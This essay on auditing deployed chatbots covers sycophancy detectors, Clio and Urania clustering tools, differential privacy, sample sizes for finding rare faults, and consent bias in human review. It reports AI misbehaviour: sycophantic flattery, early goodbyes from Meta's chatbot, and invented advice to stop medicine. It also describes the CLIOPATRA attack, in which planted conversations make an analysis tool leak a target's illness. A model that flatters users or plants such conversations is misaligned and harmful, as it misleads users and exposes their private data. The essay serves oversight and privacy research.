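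*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid most of that reading. The team, at Microsoft, built detectors for eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging people to replace human relationships with the chatbot. The detectors examine only the chatbot's answers. The team trained them on 47,062 answers to artificial prompts and had one person label 644 of those answers as a check. On labelled answers held back for testing, an average of 86 per cent of the best system's detections were correct (precision), and it found an average of 76 per cent of the real cases (recall).

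It was much less reliable at detecting claims of emotion. The test also used artificial prompts. Akpinar and colleagues then examined real conversations, but these had no labels for the behaviours, so the researchers could check whether a sample of detections was right but not how many cases the system had missed. Examining only the answers also leaves out context needed to judge them. In Marta's case, a detector could pick up that Claude called her plan exciting, but it would have no information that her first shop was losing money.

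### Has a finding changed how a model was trained?

Anthropic reported one clear case in its April 2026 study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*. It sampled a million conversations, kept about 639,000 from different users, and used a classifier to pick out requests for personal advice. A second classifier flagged sycophancy, such as Claude giving up its position when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

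Anthropic used what it had learned about relationship advice to prepare training data for two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and it also improved in other areas. The two versions may have differed in other ways, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, the case shows that a developer can use automated readers to find a fault, identify the subject where it is worst, and act on it. The key figures came from classifiers that answered a specific question, so the study supports automated measurement more than open-ended clustering.

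Sharma and colleagues recommend reward models that take account of users' long-term interests, but they do not report that Anthropic has trained one.

### What happened when outsiders used the tool

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a 2026 trial in which Anthropic let three outside groups design studies for the tool. The groups were a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies human cognition, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May, but could not see the conversations themselves. The Stanford and Oxford groups studied ordinary chats, and METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

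The results depended heavily on how a researcher worded a question. A badly worded question could misclassify conversations, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic's teams revise their questions over several weeks to address this. The outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

The groups practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the tool's answers against the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories when the groups used them on Claude's users. A developer that tests its questions on public data can therefore come to trust a measurement that fails on its private data.

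Anthropic removed one facet from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading cluster descriptions, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Its staff had reviewed every description before sharing the results, so they had a good chance of noticing any that looked wrong. They could more easily have missed a description that was plausible but wrong.

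### Why the tool can exaggerate faults

According to the appendix, the tool can make a model's behaviour look worse than it is. If researchers use the question "what did the assistant do wrong?" as a facet, the language model will find a fault in every conversation, even when the assistant did nothing wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a question about each user's attitude to running. The model might label someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is a stationary activity. Anthropic advises researchers to provide a "nothing notable" option, or to cluster only the conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

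The labels can also be too harsh. Clio's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps staff notice real problems but also produces false alarms. Agreement with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats may be labelled "overconfidence". An auditor who had just learned about the GPT-4o update might take such a label as confirmation that the same thing had happened.

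Anthropic also warns that the original Clio paper measured accuracy on facets about a conversation's topic. The paper did not validate facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, so its accuracy figures cannot support findings about either. Later work, including that of Huang and Sharma, partly fills this gap for the questions it studied, but facets for other questions still need to be validated.

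The Oxford group's study depended on judgements of both kinds. Its early results suggest that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. METR's work on how much time programmers save had a firmer basis, because METR could compare Claude's estimates of task length with completion times from an earlier study of developers. No comparable record exists of how much flattery a conversation contains.

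Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster can grow or shrink even if the model has not changed. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025) relied on classifiers. Fixed categories make it easier to compare months, but they cannot reveal a kind of behaviour that nobody included.

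### Faults too rare to form a cluster

The minimum cluster size protects individuals by hiding small groups, but it can also hide a rare fault that affects few conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio, gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Suppose a model tells a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine in one of every 10,000 conversations. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 such conversations. With that minimum, the tool would discard the cluster even if it grouped all 25 together.

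The table applies the same arithmetic to rates from the study by Sharma and colleagues.

| Behaviour | Rate | Expected cases in 250,000 | Expected cases in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented advice to stop a medicine | 0.010% | 25 | 150 |
| User appears to regret acting on Claude's advice | 0.018% | 45 | 270 |
| User appears to have adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 120 | 720 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 190 | 1,140 |

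With a minimum of 50, a study the size of the outside groups' would probably have missed the people who regretted following Claude's advice. A fault that affected 2 per cent of conversations, the same as the share of gameable users in Williams and colleagues' simulation, would produce 5,000 cases, well above the minimum.

A larger sample helps. To have about a 95 per cent chance of at least 50 cases of the medical advice, a developer would need roughly 625,000 conversations, which would cost about $305 at Clio's 2024 prices. This assumes that all the cases end up in one cluster. A tool that grouped conversations by topic might scatter them among clusters about depression, blood pressure and pregnancy, where they could be lost among harmless conversations. If a cluster of 1,000 contained 25 of them, and the model that wrote its description was given 50 summaries, about one of those summaries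 on average would be of a case, and a description of the cluster's common themes would leave it out.

A yes-or-no facet about the advice itself would avoid the scattering, but it could produce many false positives. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 1,000, it would report about 250 false cases alongside the 25 real ones. The group would be large enough to pass the minimum, and 91 per cent of it would be wrong. An auditor who could read 20 of the flagged conversations would soon discover this. Without reading any, the auditor might conclude that the fault was 11 times as common as it was.

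Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot identify rare but serious behaviour or prove that a pattern is absent. Outside privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which would make this problem worse. With a minimum of 200, a developer would need about 2.2 million conversations to have the same chance of seeing the medical advice.

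## How private are the clustering tools, and what does a guarantee cost?

A higher minimum cluster size hides more of the rare faults, so an auditor needs to know how much it improves privacy. Clio combines several protections, and its designers expect that the protections will seldom all fail at once. They can check this only by testing, and even if testers extract nothing private, a cleverer attack may still work.

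Differential privacy offers a proof instead, which holds whatever an attacker knows and however badly the language models inside the tool behave.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured the most obvious kind of leak, in which the description of a cluster repeats private details from the conversations in it. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in about 60 per cent of them. A program clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that revealed at least one. Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and had software delete anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. These measures stopped all the leaks but reduced the number of published clusters from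 54 to 32.

Neither leak rate applies directly to Clio, because Clio paraphrases, whereas Mehta chose quotation to provoke leaks, and the filter had been told what the planted strings looked like. The loss of clusters is more informative. The withheld clusters made up 41 per cent of the total but contained only about 7 per cent of the planted strings, so most of the withheld clusters must have been very small. The remaining report still covered most conversations.

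### An attack on a copy of Clio

*CLIOPATRA*, first posted in March 2026 and since accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tests an attack on these tools. An outsider who knows a few facts about someone plants conversations that resemble that person's, so that the tool groups them together. The attacker also designs them to make the tool's language models repeat the target's private details in the cluster description. A minimum cluster size gives little protection, because the attacker can supply every conversation in the cluster except the target's. Clio also requires each cluster to include several accounts, but an attacker can open more than one.

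The researchers ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and added one artificial medical conversation as the target. They repeated this for 100 targets. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had to identify an illness in the patient's medical history from a list of 47.

A language model guessing from those facts alone was right 22 per cent of the time. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker got the right answer 34 per cent of the time by searching the descriptions for keywords, and 39 per cent by having a language model read them. With Qwen, a family of open models, the figures were 71 and 81 per cent. Clio's instructions were written for Claude, which may explain some of the difference.

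These averages mix lucky guesses with real disclosures. In another version of the attack, the attacker guessed only when a description appeared to name the illness. With Claude models, those guesses were always right. The table shows how often an attacker who knew five symptoms, instead of one, could make such a guess.

| Conversations analysed | Targets for whom the attacker made a guess |
|---|---|
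| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

Larger datasets gave more protection because the planted conversations ended up beside the target's less often. The last figure is a rough estimate of the rate because it represents only two people out of 100, though the tool failed completely for those two.

Clio's final protection, a model that checks descriptions for private details, didn't help. The researchers gave it 163 descriptions, produced with four model families, from which the attacker had confidently extracted the illness. It rejected none of them and gave more than half the highest privacy score. Its stated reason was that age, gender and common medical conditions are general information. Although each detail is general on its own, the combination can identify a patient to someone who knows them.

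The medical conversations were artificial, and the researchers made sure each one stated the details the attack relied on. In a smaller test, the attack also extracted secret access keys from 56 of 100 artificial programming requests. The researchers argue that similar tools at Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have comparable weaknesses, but they did not test those tools. OpenAI's tool sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only totals for at least 100 users, so an attacker has less text to manipulate.

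### Would the attack work on the real system?

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what the attacker would gain. The company announces the period a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the study would address. The planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic and then get past Anthropic's staff, who in the 2026 pilot read every cluster description before sharing it.

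Sampling makes the attack harder in another way, because the target's conversation must be selected too. If a study draws one conversation in 400, the target's has a 1 in 400 chance of being included, however many others the attacker plants.

Anthropic also had the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London test the pilot's results. The lab had two weeks, the cluster descriptions, $1,000 of Claude credit and a threat model, which describes the attackers and harms a system should withstand. The attacker in this one is a competent outsider who knows how the tool works, can use public records and the most capable AI models, and wants to link an individual, a small group or an organisation to something private. The Imperial team identified nobody and found no violation of the threat model.

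This result is compatible with the attack on the copy, because the Imperial team examined finished descriptions of ordinary traffic, and planted conversations count as impractical under the threat model. The audit is therefore good evidence that the published data did not expose users to a determined reader, but it did not test whether someone could have caused a disclosure by planting conversations in advance.

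The revised version of *CLIOPATRA* replies that outside access makes such an arrangement more likely. Someone who helps design a study, or an acquaintance of theirs, could know its details beforehand and plant matching conversations. Clio's privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, potentially millions. The paper cites Anthropic's own threat report as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate on that scale.

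This is a reasonable objection to a programme that Anthropic hopes to expand. But nobody has demonstrated the attack on the live system, and the outside researchers in the pilot could not run the tool themselves. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic wrote the threat model for the Imperial test. Peter Kairouz of Google Research, one of the three researchers behind the attack, also helped develop Urania, a differentially private alternative to Clio. His involvement is relevant to the paper's case for formal guarantees, though it does not invalidate the measurements.

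### How Urania protects a conversation

In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out to produce descriptions like Clio's with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Suppose Urania analyses the conversation in which Marta, the bakery owner, asked about borrowing money for a second shop. As in Clio, a language model first summarises the conversation, and another model turns the summary into an embedding.

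Urania then clusters the embeddings using a version of k-means with added noise, so that including or removing Marta's conversation barely changes the probability of any set of centres. Ordinary k-means could place a centre almost exactly on one unusual conversation, and the centre's position would reveal something about that conversation. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but does not publish the assignments.

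Next, Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and skips clusters whose noisy count is below a threshold. It samples conversations from the remaining clusters, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. For Marta's conversation, it might choose "business" and "finance". Urania counts how often each keyword on the list occurs in the cluster and adds noise to every count, including counts of zero. It keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts, and a language model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

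The model that writes the description never receives the conversations, so instructions hidden in them cannot make it repeat what Marta wrote. The description also needs no separate privacy check, because anything computed from a differentially private result is equally private if the computation does not return to the original data, a rule called post-processing. Knop and Liu (2025) emphasise in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the guarantee therefore does not depend on a model's skill at removing personal details. The guarantee also limits the effect of Marta's conversation regardless of who wrote the others, so planting many conversations does not weaken it.

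Each step that uses the conversations adds to the total epsilon:

ε(total) = ε(clusters) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords)

The three amounts add up because Marta's conversation affects all three results, and an attacker could combine what each reveals. Her conversation belongs to only one cluster, so the keyword counts for all the clusters add to the total only once. With an epsilon of 2 for the clusters, 1 for the sizes and 1 for the keywords, the total is 4. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues also drew the keyword list from the conversations, which added an epsilon of 1 and brought the total to 5.

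### What the guarantee costs

Clio's code is not public, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version without a formal privacy guarantee and ran it and Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations. They treated the topics in the simplified version's summaries as correct and measured how many of those topics Urania recovered.

| Privacy setting | ε for clusters | ε for keywords | Total ε, including sizes and keyword list | Topics recovered |
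|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | No guarantee | 90.7% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

In the first row, Urania added no noise but still wrote its descriptions from keywords, and it missed about 9 per cent of the topics. Some of that loss may be chance variation between runs. The much larger losses in the other rows came mainly from the noise.

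None of these settings gives a strong guarantee. The strictest still allows one conversation to multiply the probability of a result by about 148, and the weakest by about 24 million. These are worst cases, and the noise can hinder a real attack even when the formal limit is weak. *CLIOPATRA* tested an attack on a simplified version of Urania with an epsilon of 25. With Claude models, 48 per cent of the confident guesses were right, compared with 100 per cent against Clio, because the noise often put an unrelated illness into the description. With an epsilon of 50, 65 per cent were right, and with Qwen models all of them were.

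Liu and colleagues ran their own leakage test on artificial conversations, where a score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the version without formal protection. Since the attack barely worked even on that version, the test is weak evidence for Urania's privacy, and the proof is much stronger evidence.

Clustering caused much of the lost coverage. As the noise increased, the algorithm placed many centres far from any conversations, and the number of final clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. The first tightening of the privacy setting removed 11 per cent of the summaries but 36 per cent of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that private clustering systematically excludes some kinds of conversation, but they could not determine which. *CALLIOPE* (2026), a more recent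 system for finding topics privately, avoids embeddings, partly because private clustering of this kind is "notoriously challenging".

Language models that compared the two tools' descriptions preferred Urania's in 62 to 70 per cent of cases, but both tools averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when another test scored each description separately. For example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the unprotected tool put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A judge may find the second title broad and well written, but an auditor looking for a fault in Russian conversations would learn nothing from it.

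A large developer might lose less accuracy than these results suggest, because the noise needed to protect one conversation does not grow with the dataset and so matters less when the true counts are larger. However, Urania's guarantee protects individual conversations rather than users, so frequent users have weaker protection.

A guarantee can also make a study possible. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how Google used Urania to analyse people's requests for AI-generated images. Google restricts access to the images especially tightly, so the researchers could not have done the study if it had required analysing them directly. They also had a model answer multiple-choice questions about each conversation and protected the totals with noise. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes combining differential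 privacy with secure enclaves.

### Which behaviour disappears first?

Minimum cluster sizes, noise and a fixed vocabulary all make rare or unexpected behaviour harder to see. In Mehta's experiment, the minimum cluster size removed many small groups but few conversations.

Urania's formula gives the noise on each keyword count a standard deviation of about 7 at the strictest setting in the table. If a cluster has 200 unused keywords, noise alone will give about 15 of them a count of at least 10. A keyword that applied to ten conversations would be hard to distinguish from these. At the weakest setting, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the same keyword would stand out.

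*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) measured a similar effect with a different method, which starts from a fixed list of concepts. In the main tests, each record divides a total weight of at most 1 among up to three concepts. The system adds up the weights, adds noise and publishes the ten concepts with the highest totals. To see when a concept would appear, Razeghi inserted artificial records that expressed one concept already on the list. The system seldom published that concept when it had few such records, and generally published it more often as their number grew.

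Common concepts survived much better. Razeghi also tested a version that capped each person's total contribution, so the guarantee covered everything the person had written. Even with noise added to every concept, the ten published concepts had nearly as much total weight as the true top ten at every privacy level tested. However, the records were product and restaurant reviews, and publishing only ten concepts would exclude a rare one even without noise. The fixed list also lets auditors compare the same concepts before and after a model update. Urania forms new clusters for each dataset, so its groups may not correspond between runs.

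A fixed list cannot describe anything its vocabulary does not cover. The Russian conversation illustrates this, and so would behaviour such as Meta's chatbot saying goodbye too early, if the list had no suitable word for it. At the "low" privacy setting, Urania recovered 58.9 per cent of topics with a list drawn up by a language model, compared with 46.1 per cent with one based on word frequencies. An auditor could add terms such as "flattery" or "encourages dependence" without weakening privacy, as long as the choice did not depend on the private conversations. The tool would also have to summarise what the assistant did, not only what the user asked for.

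These experiments measured topics, planted strings and one known concept. None planted a learned fault at a known rate and checked whether a clustering tool still reported it as the protections became stricter. The claim that rare misbehaviour would disappear in the same way is therefore an inference, but a well-founded one, because the tools apply the same thresholds and noise to a cluster about behaviour as to one about cooking.

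Noise causes much less trouble when an auditor already knows what to count. Suppose a classifier checks 250,000 conversations, each from a different person, for advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and finds 25 cases. If the developer publishes only that total, with an epsilon of 1, the noisy figure has about a 97 per cent chance of being between 22 and 28. The classifier's mistakes would probably distort the result far more than the noise would.

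## How many conversations must people read, and whose?

To find out how often a classifier is wrong, someone has to read some of the conversations it judged. Christakis (2026) compared chatbot providers' terms in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and found that every provider in the comparison reserves the right to have people read conversations. Reviewers can't read every conversation, so what they find depends on how many they read and how the developer picks them.

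### Who reads, and which conversations

A developer can read conversations chosen at random, volunteered by users, rated or reported by users, or flagged by software. Only a random sample directly shows how common a fault is among all users. The other methods may find more faults per hour of reading, but they leave out users who never volunteer, rate or report conversations, and conversations the software doesn't flag.

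Google uses several of these methods for its Gemini chatbot, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read "a subset of chats", judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Users can stop this by turning off the Keep Activity setting. Even with it off, if they send feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of their recent chats, and a trained team reviews them. Reviewers may also read chats for safety reasons whatever the setting. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

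OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, to help users or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It logs every access. Even after a user opts out, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send the whole conversation to training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic detaches a conversation from the user's ID before any review and limits access to a few people who work on model training, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

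These documents are vague about quantity. Google refers to "a subset" of chats, OpenAI to "a limited number" of staff, and Anthropic to "a small number". Outsiders therefore can't calculate how likely reviewers are to find a rare fault.

### How many readings a rare fault takes

Suppose a share p of the records is bad and someone reads n records picked at random. Each reading misses the bad records with probability 1 − p, and all n readings miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

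chance of meeting at least one bad record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Take 250 bad records in a million, 250 being the number of planted documents that was enough for the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. Then p is 0.00025. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting one, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00025) ≈ 12,000

One person would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read 12,000 conversations at two minutes each. A large company could easily pay for that once, but it could not repeat the reading for every version of a model that it updates several times a day, as Cursor does.

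If a fraction p of records are bad, someone must read about 3/p randomly chosen records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad one. Conversely, if someone reads n records and finds nothing wrong, the true rate is probably below 3/n. An auditor who reads 1,000 conversations and finds no fault has therefore ruled out only rates above about 0.3 per cent, which could still mean almost 3,000 bad records in a million.

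These calculations assume that the reader recognises every bad record they read. If the reader recognises only a share s of them, p becomes p × s. A reader who spots half needs about 24,000 readings, and one who spots a fifth needs about 60,000. Shares this low are plausible because harm like that in Williams and colleagues' booking simulation can look like considerate advice. A vote for a false financial story looks like any other vote unless the reader checks the story.

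Some faults are invisible in a single record. A reader would have needed to see several of the early goodbyes from Meta's chatbot to suspect a habit. A team would need to read about 25,000 records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least three of the 250 bad ones. If ten people shared the work, each would find fewer than one on average, so they might never notice the pattern unless they compared what they had found.

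### Letting software narrow the search

A classifier can greatly reduce the reading. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the bad records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. Out of a million records, it flags 225 of the 250 bad ones and about 9,998 good ones, roughly 10,200 in all. About 2.2 per cent of the flagged records are bad, which is 88 times the rate in the whole dataset. Reading about 135 randomly chosen flagged records therefore gives the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad record as reading 12,000 chosen at random from the whole dataset, and it takes less than five hours instead of ten weeks.

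The saving depends on the share of bad records that the classifier catches, which an auditor seldom knows for a fault nobody has described. The table varies only this share and keeps false alarms at 1 per cent.

| Bad records caught | Bad records among the flags | Share of flags that are right | Flags to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 225 | 2.2% | 135 |
| 50% | 125 | 1.2% | 240 |
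| 10% | 25 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 1% | 2 or 3 | 0.025% | Reading all 10,000 gives 92% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | Impossible |

Even a mediocre classifier saves reviewers a lot of reading if it responds to the fault at all. But developers train classifiers on examples of faults they already know about, so a classifier may catch almost no instances of a new habit the model has picked up. Reviewers will then find only the faults the classifier was trained to detect, and they may take the absence of others in the flagged conversations as evidence that the model has none.

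Reviewers cannot detect this weakness by reading the flagged records either. They would learn how many flags are wrong, but the records the classifier missed are among the 990,000 it did not flag. Even with the 90 per cent classifier, a reviewer would need about 119,000 readings from those records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 25 bad ones.

An auditor should therefore spend part of the time reading conversations that no software selected. A random sample of 3,000 takes about 100 hours to read. If 250 records in a million are bad, the sample has only about a 53 per cent chance of including at least one. But reading it would probably expose an unfamiliar fault that affected more than 0.1 per cent of conversations, provided the readers recognised it.

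### People who never volunteer

Asking for consent respects users' privacy better than reading their chats without it, but it changes which conversations reviewers see. If people harmed by a model volunteer less often than others, the share of bad records in the sample falls roughly in proportion:

share in the sample ≈ p × (volunteering rate of affected users / volunteering rate of others)

Suppose 20 per cent of ordinary users volunteer their chats, but only 2 per cent of the affected users do. Because of this consent bias, people must read 120,000 chats instead of 12,000. A bigger sample does not correct the bias, and if none of the affected users volunteers, no sample is large enough to include their chats.

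Users have good reasons to withhold their conversations. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82 per cent of survey respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. People who publish links to their chats probably pick ones they think appropriate or valuable, according to *ShareChat* (2025), which collected such links. Public collections also attract particular kinds of use. Tamkin and colleagues compared two of them with Claude's traffic and found that WildChat contained many requests for image-generation prompts, while LMSYS-1M-Chat had more conversations in which people tested a model's limits.

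The best direct evidence on who shares private chats comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories. The donors had used the service for longer, disclosed more about themselves to it, were more often single and reported lower well-being. An auditor looking for harm to vulnerable people might find it more easily in such a sample than in a random one, but would overestimate how common it was.

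Another comparison found almost no difference. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers asked 767 established ChatGPT users to also share their history on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The 425 who agreed had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, against 0.259 for the rest. But these people had already passed through one selection, so the result is weak evidence about users who would refuse the first request.

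Researchers without other access to conversations sometimes have to rely on volunteers. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan sold to the researchers. A program on each participant's own computer removed names and similar details before the upload. The sample is large and comes from countries that such studies often neglect, but the researchers acknowledge that it represents only people on a crowdwork platform who were willing to sell their chat history.

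Medicine has studied the problem for longer, because researchers can check a consenting sample against complete hospital records. Macleod and Watt (*The impact of consent on observational research*, 2008) first compared the care of 421 women with breast cancer in affluent and deprived parts of Glasgow, using hospital records that they did not then need consent to read. They later repeated the analysis with only the 177 women who had returned a questionnaire. In the full data, 12 per cent of the women already had advanced cancer at diagnosis, most of them from deprived areas. The smaller sample included none of these women. It also suggested that women from deprived areas received radiotherapy much more often than those from affluent areas (51 per cent against 31), a difference absent from the full records.

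Few of the missing women had refused to take part. Macleod and Watt sent the questionnaire only to survivors whose cancer had been operable, and some doctors' practices did not cooperate. If anything, this makes the case more relevant to chatbots, because a user who deletes the app after disastrous advice, or who is in hospital, may be out of reach by the time a developer asks for permission.

The way a developer asks for consent can also affect how many people take part and who they are. In *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies of health records, one of which had tried both methods. In that study, 21 per cent of people took part when they had to agree actively (opt-in), compared with 95.6 per cent when they were included unless they objected (opt-out). Opt-in does not always produce a small sample. The average consent rate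 across the studies that used it was 84 per cent, but their samples were less representative. *REPRESENT* found that 64 per cent of more than 40,000 patients at a Swiss hospital had not given opt-in consent. Those who had were older and better off, and were less likely to have dementia or a drug problem.

The bias does not always involve the trait an auditor cares about. *Consenting to health record linkage* found that, in a British survey of the general population, consent varied with people's social and demographic characteristics but not with their health. It is an open question whether users who have been flattered into a bad decision share their chats at a different rate from other users, and a developer could answer it only by comparing volunteers with everyone else.

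### The voice-assistant recordings of 2019

Technology companies faced this choice before chatbots became popular. According to Silicon Republic, an anonymous contractor told *The Guardian* in July 2019 that people grading recordings from Apple's voice assistant, Siri, heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, and that many of the recordings had started by accident. Apple did not attach the recordings to users' Apple IDs, but a recording could still identify someone who said their own name. The law firm Beasley Allen, citing press reports, describes 300 workers at one contractor in Cork who each had to review 1,000 recordings per shift.

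Like Apple, Amazon and Google had people listen to samples of recordings, according to MacSurfer's *Apple contractors hear confidential details from Siri, a whistleblower claims*. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) cites earlier Bloomberg reporting that thousands of reviewers transcribed clips from Amazon's Alexa assistant.

Apple suspended grading worldwide within days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Apple says its contractors will stop listening to users through Siri* (2019). Four weeks later it apologised and announced new rules in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019). Apple would stop keeping audio by default, and only its own employees would listen to recordings, which would come only from users who opted in. These reviewers would try to delete any recording that Siri had started by mistake. SiliconANGLE's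 *Apple apologizes for human reviews of Siri conversations, will make program opt-in* (2019) points out that users could not leave the quality programme altogether, because Apple would keep using computer-generated transcripts from everyone.

Before the change, Apple's reviewers had graded less than 0.2 per cent of Siri requests, checking whether the user meant to wake Siri, whether it recognised the words correctly and whether it answered well. Afterwards, they could still spot a bad answer from a transcript. But the transcript contained Siri's interpretation of the user's words, so reviewers needed audio to check it reliably, and only volunteers supplied audio. If people with unusual accents opted in less often than others, reviewers would have heard fewer of the mistakes that affected them.

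Apple had good reason to delete accidental recordings, which were the worst intrusion, but deleting them also destroyed evidence of a fault that reviewers were there to find. Apple could still count the recordings first, but nobody could later work out what had set Siri off.

### Contractors who read chats

Similar reports about chatbots followed. In August 2025, four contract workers told Business Insider that they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses while reviewing conversations with Meta's AI. Some users had sent selfies or explicit photos. The workers said unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other companies, according to Smith. Meta replied that it deliberately limits what contractors see but lets them access some personal information for personalisation projects.

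A year later, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents showed that part of their job was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it presenting itself as human. OpenAI therefore already uses sampled review on this scale to try to correct a learned behaviour. But the contractors were working on a fault that OpenAI had known about for more than a year, so the documents don't show that readers can discover a new one.

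The reviewers do not see usernames. They are shown a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes past uses and the region where the person may live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). That summary could help a reviewer judge an answer, such as whether ChatGPT should have encouraged someone to start a business when it had a record of their debts. But it also makes the person easier to identify. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal details, but acknowledges that it can miss unusual identifiers.

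Constantin argues that, under European law, a reviewer's inability to identify users does not excuse a company from telling them about such reviews. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the duty to inform people applies when a company collects their data, and depends on what that company knows. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have allowed it.

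People who learn from a news story that reviewers read conversations may opt out, which shrinks the sample in ways the developer did not choose. The work can also be hard on reviewers, and Tamkin and colleagues cite its repetitiveness and distressing content as reasons to avoid human review where a tool can do the job.

### Has reading a sample caught a learned behaviour?

No developer appears to have published a study in which people read a random sample of private conversations, listed the faults the model had learned, and compared that list with the faults software had caught. The closest case is from Meta, where Han and colleagues noticed that the model was saying goodbye too early, partly by reading its answers. The expert testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, and whom OpenAI overruled, were chatting with the model themselves rather than reading users' conversations.

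There is better evidence on how to choose the conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, took conversations from real use and had an unreleased model write new answers to them. OpenAI could then search those answers for new faults and estimate how common each would be after release. It tested this method on four models in the GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4 it made its predictions without seeing the outcome. The method predicted rates of misbehaviour better than tests built from conversations picked because they were likely to cause trouble. OpenAI explains that ordinary tests usually start from a particular fault and favour situations in which it has already occurred.

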